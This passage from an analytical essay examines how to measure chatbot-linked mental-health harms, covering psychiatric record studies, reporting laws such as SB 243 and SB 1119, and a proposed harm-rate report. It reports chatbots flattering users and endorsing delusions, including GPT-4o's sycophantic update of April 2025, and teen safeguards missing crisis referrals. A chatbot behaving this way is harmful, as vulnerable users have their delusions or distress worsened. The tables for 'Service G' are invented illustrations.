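Linked records would help with all of these designs, but the published record studies use only clinicians' notes. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in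 seemingly constructive ways, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's weekly percentage of users with signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure covers several kinds of harm in psychiatric patients over nearly three years, while OpenAI's covers signs among all its users in one week.

Østergaard says the 38 cases are only a small part of the total. That is plausible, since staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. Mentions of harm rose over time, but he thinks part of the rise came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. The university says the study doesn't show direct causation. When a note records that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT, we still don't know how strong the delusion would have been without those conversations.

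A larger American study found fewer cases. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The Danish share for delusions alone is 0.02%, so the two studies differ less on this measure than in their headline figures. Neither gives an incidence rate among chatbot users, because the number of patients who used chatbots is unknown in both.

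The Vanderbilt team searched notes for AI keywords, and three raters then read the notes. The abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, lists two comparison groups, one of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use and one of 17 who had used AI in ways the raters considered neutral. The first group is a warning that a search for "AI" in psychiatric notes finds as many people who have delusions about the technology as people whose psychosis might be connected with using it.

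In 64% of the 28 linked cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. In another 21%, they judged that it was the subject of the delusion. They rarely judged that it had set off new symptoms. If they are right, comparing the incidence of psychosis in users and non-users would miss most of the harm, and researchers would also need to measure the severity and length of episodes. However, the rating system has not been clinically validated, and it is difficult to tell from notes whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

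Of the linked cases, 61% were in a first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of people who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in an early episode are vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. The difference could also arise because these patients are younger and use chatbots more, or because doctors ask them more about recent events. Sheffield says there is evidence that AI could worsen psychosis in its early stages, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. I think Sheffield is more likely to be right, because chatbots have often endorsed delusions in tests and logs, but the record studies alone don't settle the question.

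UCSF is planning a study with Stanford that would add the missing chat logs and compare them with patients' mental health history and treatment records to look for markers of a crisis. This could show whether the chats changed before or after the symptoms did. Because the study covers people with mental illness, it won't give the background rate for ordinary users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

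On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Most of the dated reports to the Human Line Project date the start of the harm to the second or third quarter of 2025, so the update is an obvious possible cause.

There are several other explanations:

- ChatGPT's user base was growing by about a quarter every three months, so harms would have increased even at a constant risk per user.
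- Reporting delays would have made harms from later in the year look rarer than they were.
- News stories about chatbots and delusions that summer gave people a name for what had happened to them.
- OpenAI changed other things. Earlier in April, it had given paying users a memory feature that drew on all their past chats.
- GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update and remained the default until August. The model in general may have done more harm than its worst few days.

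The Vanderbilt researchers favour a version of the last explanation, noting that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's first release in May 2024. But growth in use alone could produce nearly the same split. Suppose ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users until January 2024 (an overestimate for the early months), grew steadily to 850 million by December 2025 and then levelled off at 900 million. More than 80% of its use during the study period would then fall after GPT-4o's release. At a constant risk per user-week, we would expect about 23 of the 28 cases to come after the release. Also, only 53.6% of the cases matched the search word "ChatGPT".

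If the April update was responsible, new onsets should have risen within days or weeks of 25 April among people who used ChatGPT then, but not among users of other chatbots. The Human Line Project reports can't test this because their dates are no more precise than the month. Hospital records have exact dates but too few cases. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million people and would normally have four first episodes of psychosis in any four days. If half of its residents had used ChatGPT and the update had doubled their risk for four days, there would have been two more episodes.

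ChatGPT had about half a billion weekly users worldwide at the time. Even without using it, they would have had roughly 1,460 first episodes in four days. Doubling that number would be a serious harm, but the extra episodes would be spread over so many health systems that perhaps none would notice.

OpenAI could look for a jump in the number of users its classifier flagged for the first time, and compare people who received the update on the first day with those who received it later. Even a clear jump could overstate the harm, since a more agreeable chatbot might encourage people to write down beliefs they already held. The comparison could also miss harm, because a few days of flattery could start a slow decline that the classifier flagged only in June, after the comparison group had also received the update.

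### A proposed study of teenage depression

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare studying AI's health effects from company data, which leave out non-users, to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They note that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes, and they sketch a study that would include non-users.

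The study would enrol teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months, using self-reports and app logs. A case would be a clinical diagnosis of depression or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for adolescents scored from 0 to 27. The analysis would allow chatbot use to vary over time and adjust for initial mental health, family circumstances, social media use and peer relationships.

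Depression is a sensible choice because it is common. If 8% of teenagers developed it in a year (an invented figure), a one-year study of 5,000 would have 400 cases. At the pooled adult rate, we would expect about one case of psychosis in the same study. But a teenager who scores 11 on the questionnaire during one bad week would count as a case of depression, so I would want a second questionnaire or an interview to confirm each case.

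Parikh and colleagues expect confounding by indication here as well. It is also hard to separate the chatbot's own effect from the effect of losing the activities it replaces, such as sleep. Researchers estimating the chatbot's total effect shouldn't adjust for those activities.

They also argue that AI breaks a standard assumption of causal studies, the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, because one person's exposure can affect other people and the "same" exposure is different for each person.

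Comparing users with non-users assumes that a teenager's outcome depends only on their own chatbot use. But if half of a class confides in chatbots instead of friends, the other half may become lonelier without ever using one. The comparison would then understate the harm, because both groups are worse off. Parikh and colleagues are mainly concerned with algorithms that shape what a whole group sees, and the problem is probably smaller for private chats. Researchers could reduce it by comparing whole schools, for example by limiting chatbot use in randomly chosen ones.

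The assumption also requires an hour of use to be the same exposure for everyone, but a chatbot adapts to each user. One teenager may spend the hour on algebra and another on a romance with an invented character, and a model update may change the responses both receive. A study can still estimate the average effect of using a particular service in a particular year. That average may not apply to another service, or to the same service after an update, unless researchers record which model each teenager used and what they used it for.

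## What companies and laws report now, and what a comparable report needs

Laws in the European Union, California and New York now make AI companies report some kinds of harm. The reports required by the laws in the table would not show the public how many of a chatbot's users come to harm for a given amount of use. The first five rows largely follow Mengesha and colleagues' summary of the rules as of May 2026.

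| Law | Who reports | What they report | Exposure required? | Results public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No | No duty to publish |
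| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing routine, but they must collect and analyse data on systems in use | No set method | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No | No duty to publish |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No | No duty to publish |
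| California SB 243, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | No | Yes |

Under the EU Act, an incident is serious if, among other things, it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A suicide after long conversations with a general chatbot would more likely fall under Article 55 than Article 73, because the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The company would have nothing to report until it decided that its model had led to the death. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two articles go to different bodies, that nobody has to combine them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

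Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current text of the Act will show whether the August 2026 date still applies.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address a different problem. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to a thousand suicides over a year would not meet that definition, because each death is a separate incident.

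### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the only law in the table that will produce public numbers about chatbots and suicide. It requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year and their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

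Under SB 243, the report "shall include only the information listed", so an operator can't add its number of users or hours of use. It could publish those figures separately, but the law doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only in California. If one company counted referrals for all its users and another only for Californians, the first could report many times as many referrals even if both companies' users had the same rate of distress.

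An earlier version of California's law would have been more useful. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Independent auditors would have checked compliance and, according to a California Assembly analysis, operators would have had to publish a summary of the findings. A California Legislature analysis of a later version lists the referral count instead of those two measures. The enacted law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require them to report the measurement.

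It isn't obvious which services must report. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how the company advertises them, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Many people use ChatGPT as a companion, although the analysis of the later version contrasts it and Google's Gemini with services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI.

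California added a second law in September 2026. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supports it. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, leaves the referral count unchanged. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027, and several of them affect what researchers could measure:

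- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators must assess the risks to children and summarise any evaluation of each type of harm.
- By default, children can chat for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change this.
- If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
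- If an operator has sent such a notice, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.
- Members of the public must be able to report incidents to the operator.

The rule on keeping records solves only part of the problem of disappearing chats, because it preserves only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. Researchers would still lack records of similar children who came to no harm. The time limits will change exposure halfway through 2027. If referrals to minors fall that year, nobody will be able to tell from the count whether the chatbot became safer or children used it less.

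SB 1119 requires independent audits of whether operators comply, but audit reports the attorney general receives are confidential. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists an annual public report, a state complaints channel and access for researchers to anonymised audit data. The official digest of the enacted law mentions none of these.

### Why more referrals can mean several things

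A crisis referral records that a safeguard operated. The number of referrals depends on how often users need one, how often the system notices, and how often it makes a mistake:

referrals = occasions that warrant one × share detected + mistaken referrals

In the invented table below, referrals rise from 80,000 to 102,500 for three different reasons.

| Scenario | Occasions that warrant a referral | Share detected | Mistaken referrals | Total referrals |
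| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100,000 | 75% | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| More distress | 130,000 | 75% | 5,000 | 102,500 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 97.5% | 5,000 | 102,500 |
| More false alarms | 100,000 | 75% | 27,500 | 102,500 |

The first change is bad for users, the second is good for them, and the third is mostly a nuisance. Changes can also offset each other in the total. If distress fell by a fifth while detection improved to 95%, users would be better off in both respects, but the total would be 81,000, almost the same as before. SB 243 also counts referrals rather than people, so one user who sees a hotline number twenty times counts as much as twenty users who each see it once.

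In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published its test of ChatGPT's teen mode. It had run the same prompts before and after the mode launched on 18 August. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI defended itself by saying that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period.

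Both claims could be true. The number of hotline displays could rise because ChatGPT detected more crises, because teenagers had more crises once school started, or because OpenAI now classed more accounts as under 18. Even if detection had improved, ChatGPT could still miss one crisis in four.

The institute's figure is a share of a known total, because its testers wrote the conversations and decided which ones needed a referral. A company's raw count can't provide that share. But the test doesn't show how often real teenagers have such conversations, and OpenAI might disagree about which ones warranted a hotline number. To estimate how many teenagers in crisis get no referral, we would need both the share of crises detected in a test like this one and the number of crises in real traffic.

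### The dispute over missing parental alerts

OpenAI and the institute disagreed more sharply about whether the dozen or more test accounts that produced no alerts to parents had been linked to a parent's account for long enough. OpenAI said in a statement that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)).

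The conclusion depends heavily on the number of active accounts. Suppose each active account provided one independent test. With 12 active accounts and no alerts, the upper 95% bound on the chance of an alert is 22%, so the system misses most cases. With only four, the bound is 53%, and the system might work about half the time. Siegel's "several" could mean either number, so it leaves unclear which finding applies.

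Some accounts did produce alerts. Tech Times UK reports two across 450 safety prompts, and Fowler's count, given earlier, was four across more than 4,000 prompts. Dividing alerts by prompts gives 0.4% and 0.1%, but neither is a failure rate because most of the prompts didn't require an alert. The right denominator is the number of conversations that took place on active, linked accounts and met OpenAI's own threshold for telling a parent. Common Sense Media and OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by agreeing on a set of conversations and repeating the test on accounts linked for at least a week.

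A published total of parental alerts would be even harder to interpret than a total of referrals, because an alert also requires the teenager's account to be linked to a parent's. If 10% of teenagers had linked accounts and the system detected half of serious crises, parents would hear about only 5% of all serious crises. If twice as many parents linked their accounts, the total would double with no change in detection.

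The test also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately uses several signals and may take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age. Any harm rate broken down by age would therefore count a teenager on an adult account as an adult.

ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. It still gave ChatGPT its "unacceptable risk" rating for everyone under 18.

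### What companies have published

The table lists published figures on distress, chatbot behaviour and heavy use. Where an entry is marked "Not checked", the company may well have published something relevant.

| Company and figure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Error estimate | Repeat users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, signs of distress (October 2025) | Users with signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or attachment | Weekly active users | One week | No precision or recall | No count across weeks |
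| OpenAI, teenagers' use (October 2026) | Teenagers who chat for over three hours straight | Teenagers using ChatGPT | Not in press reports | Not in press reports | Not in press reports |
| OpenAI, hotline displays (October 2026) | Hotline resources shown to under-18s | Not in press reports | The period of the outside test | Not in press reports | Not in press reports |
| Anthropic, disempowerment (2026) | Conversations with severe potential for disempowerment | About 1.5 million conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Comparison with a human labeller on 50 conversations | Not followed between conversations |
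| Google, Meta, Character.AI and others | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

No two of the four figures are comparable. OpenAI's first figure counts people in distress, and Anthropic's counts conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Even if Anthropic's figure were converted into a share of users, the two would still measure different things. Anthropic gives more information about errors, while OpenAI's unit is closer to the one a health official needs.

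OpenAI's second figure is useful because it measures exposure. Geo News also reports that OpenAI used its figures on break reminders as evidence that its steps to regulate teenagers' use were working. But without harm rates for light and heavy users, we can't tell how much harm shorter sessions would prevent.

Even a count of users needs a time window. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* referred to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, a month after the company reported more than a billion weekly users. The service grew very quickly if both counts are weekly, but it may not have grown at all if the newer one is monthly.

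Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers and place platform transparency reports in the top tier, alongside vehicle crash filings and drug-safety registries. That ranking is too high for current transparency reports. A report belongs in the top tier only if its numerator measures harm and it includes a matching denominator.

### Two industries that report exposure

Drug companies send regulators periodic safety reports that include an estimate of how many people took the drug and for how long. The international format, the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report, covers exposure since launch and since the previous report, broken down by characteristics such as age and sex where the data allow. In the EU, reports are normally due every six months for the first two years on the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years.

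Drug companies often estimate patient-years from sales. For example, 36.5 million tablets of a drug taken once a day are equivalent to about 100,000 patient-years. If the company received 50 reports of liver injury that year and 100 the next, the regulator could check whether sales had also doubled, to avoid mistaking wider use for greater danger. The regulator would still not know what share of injuries had been reported.

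For self-driving cars, California's mileage reports measure exposure, as patient-years do in medical studies. The federal order on crash reporting doesn't require mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles driven to calculate crash rates from the federal data.

| | Drugs | Self-driving test cars in California | Chatbots under SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerator | Suspected side effects that someone reported | Collisions | Crisis referrals |
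| Exposure | Patient-years, often estimated from sales | Miles driven | None |
| Main weakness | Nobody knows what share of side effects goes unreported | Some miles are harder than others | The count combines distress, detection and use |

Chatbot companies have better exposure data than drug companies because they have the time of every message, whereas a drug company doesn't know whether a patient took the tablets. Chatbot companies' data on outcomes is weaker, since outcomes often don't appear in the chat log. The laws omit exposure, which is the part of a harm rate that chatbot companies could report most easily.

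Drug reports also use a standard medical dictionary to classify side effects. There is no equivalent for signs of suicidal planning or delusion in a conversation. Without one, two companies could publish rates that nobody can compare, even if both supply perfect exposure data.

### A minimum report

A comparable report would need at least these seven items, for each kind of harm:

1. The case definition, with the classifier's precision and recall in each usage band and the number of cases reviewers checked.
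2. New and repeat episodes, counted separately, and the rule for when a new episode begins.
3. User-weeks and hours of use for each usage band and age group.
4. The share of new users who become cases within 1, 6 and 12 months of joining, with people who leave kept in the denominator.
5. The number of people who quit, deleted their accounts, were banned or are known to have died.
6. Separate rates for each model version, both crude and adjusted for age and hours of use.
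7. Confidence intervals that include the classifier's errors as well as chance.

The European Commission could add such a report to its rules without creating a new duty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 and the code of practice for general-purpose models already require companies to collect and analyse data after release, but don't specify how to analyse the data.

An invented service, G, might complete the report for 2027 as follows. G averages 10 million weekly users. A case is a user who states a plan or an intention to attempt suicide. Fiction and questions about other people don't count. A new episode begins only after eight weeks without such a statement. Light use means under 2 hours a week, medium use 2 to 10, and heavy use over 10.

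| Age and usage band | User-weeks | Hours of use | New episodes | Rate per 100,000 user-weeks (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 18, light | 40 million | 20 million | 1,600 | 4 (3.5–4.6) |
| Under 18, medium | 9 million | 36 million | 1,080 | 12 (10.7–13.4) |
| Under 18, heavy | 1 million | 20 million | 600 | 60 (54–67) |
| Adult, light | 380 million | 190 million | 7,600 | 2 (1.8–2.3) |
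| Adult, medium | 80 million | 320 million | 4,800 | 6 (5.4–6.7) |
| Adult, heavy | 10 million | 200 million | 3,000 | 30 (27–33) |
| **Total** | **520 million** | **786 million** | **18,680** | **3.6 (3.3–3.9)** |

The episode counts are estimates, corrected using the classifier's precision and recall from the next table. Clinicians checked 1,000 flagged episodes in each band to measure precision. To measure recall, they used 200 true episodes they had found without the classifier.

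| Usage band | Episodes flagged | Precision | Recall | Estimated true episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 9,200 | 60% | 60% | 9,200 |
| Medium | 8,820 | 50% | 75% | 5,880 |
| Heavy | 9,000 | 36% | 90% | 3,600 |

Without the correction, heavy users would appear to start episodes at 37 times the rate of light users. The correction reduces this to 15 times. Heavy use accounts for 2% of user-weeks and 19% of new episodes.

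A third table holds the remaining items. The new users are 2 million people who joined between July and September 2026, early enough for the company to follow each of them for 12 months and still have 60 days to check whether they had left.

| Item | Service G's figure |
| --- | --- |
| First and repeat episodes | 12,900 first episodes on record, 5,780 repeats |
| New users who became cases within 1 month | 26 per 100,000 (23–29) |
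| Within 6 months | 82 per 100,000 (76–89) |
| Within 12 months | 128 per 100,000 (118–138) |
| New users' status after 12 months | 52% quit, 6% deleted their accounts, 0.5% banned, 41.5% still active |
| Known deaths | Too few to publish, and the company learns of few deaths |
| Old model, January to June | 4.1 new episodes per 100,000 user-weeks, or 3.9 adjusted for age and hours |
| New model, July to December | 3.1 new episodes per 100,000 user-weeks, or 3.3 adjusted |

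These figures would let outsiders make comparisons that no current disclosure allows. Another service could apply G's rates to its own mix of users and see whether it had more cases than expected. A regulator could see that the rate fell by about a quarter after the model changed, but by only about 15% once adjusted for age and hours of use. The new model may have caused that 15% fall, but so may another change in July, such as California's new limits on children's use.

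Suppose 9% of users deleted their accounts in the four weeks after a first flag, compared with 0.5% of other users in an average four weeks. People in trouble would then be leaving much faster than everyone else, and the company would not know what happened to them. If some also left before the classifier flagged them, the 12-month figure could be too low.

Under SB 243, G would report one number, say 410,000 crisis referrals, and describe its protocols. Readers couldn't calculate any of the rates above from this report.

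Even the full report counts only signals of harm, so G should add a sample of users who agree to let researchers link their accounts to medical records. Suppose 100,000 volunteers had 60 hospital admissions for self-harm in a year, compared with 52 expected from population rates. The ratio would be 1.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.5, which is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. Companies that use the same definitions could pool their samples to narrow the interval.

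### Objections

**Privacy.** A company should not have to build files on suicidal users to publish statistics. The report itself needs only totals, and the company can withhold any cell with fewer than, say, ten people. OpenAI's *Signals* report already does something similar for ordinary usage, giving the share of messages by age group and showing regional data where privacy thresholds allow (OpenAI).

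Aggregation protects people's privacy in the published tables, but not while the tables are being produced. Someone has to read private conversations to validate the classifier, and the company has to recognise the same account from month to month. Reading the conversations is a fairly small privacy problem, because 3,000 checks cover a tiny share of G's users and companies already have staff who review flagged chats. To protect privacy while tracking accounts, the company needs coded account numbers and a fixed date for deleting the key that links them to users.

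A company can produce most of the report by counting from its logs. Checking 3,000 flagged episodes at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, a trivial amount of work for a service with 10 million weekly users. Measuring recall takes the most work. At G's rate for light users, reviewers reading chats at random would need to go through about 9 million user-weeks to find 200 new episodes.

No company will do that. Besides the sampling near the classifier's threshold described earlier, a company could run a second, very different classifier and review the cases where the two disagree. Both methods can miss people whose messages look harmless to any software, so the true uncertainty will be wider than the published interval. A small service could publish less. With 50,000 weekly users and G's overall rate, it would have about 93 new episodes a year, enough for a total but too few for six reliable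 rates.

A plaintiff's lawyer would want to use a table showing thousands of users with suicide plans as evidence against the company that published it. SB 243 already lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and SB 1119 lets a harmed child or their parent sue too. Companies might respond to this legal risk by measuring as little as possible.

Confidential audits avoid this, but they leave the public unable to compare services. A better compromise would follow US drug regulations, under which a side-effect report isn't necessarily an admission that the drug caused the problem. Lawmakers could give harm rates the same protection, and plaintiffs could still use the company's records in a case about a particular person. The company could publish the tables and let an auditor see the underlying data in confidence.

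Raw counts penalise companies that look harder for harm. Suppose two services each have 1,000 true episodes, but one detects 400 and the other 800. The company that detects more looks twice as dangerous. Dividing each count by recall, the share of true episodes detected, gives 1,000 for both, and the company that looks harder usually gets a narrower interval.

That correction depends on an accurate estimate of recall, so companies should test their classifiers on a shared set of conversations. An independent body would have to keep most of the set secret and replace it regularly, or companies could tune their classifiers to it. Conversations written for a test also differ from what real users type, so a shared set can show which classifier is better, but each company would still need to validate its classifier on its own traffic.

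A company could make its harm rates look lower by choosing favorable definitions. It could exclude hints of suicidal thoughts, count only users flagged at least three times, or define heavy use so broadly that the worst-affected users are averaged with many less-affected ones. As noted earlier, using a broad rather than a narrow definition changed one estimate more than twentyfold.

A regulator should set the definitions and usage bands before the year begins. When a definition has to change, companies should apply both versions for at least three months and publish both results, so that readers can see how much of any rise or fall comes from the change. An auditor that doesn't depend on the company for its next contract should rerun the calculation on a random sample of accounts. The audits in SB 1119 could be a starting point, but they check whether an operator follows the law, and a company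 could pass one without estimating how many of its users come to harm.
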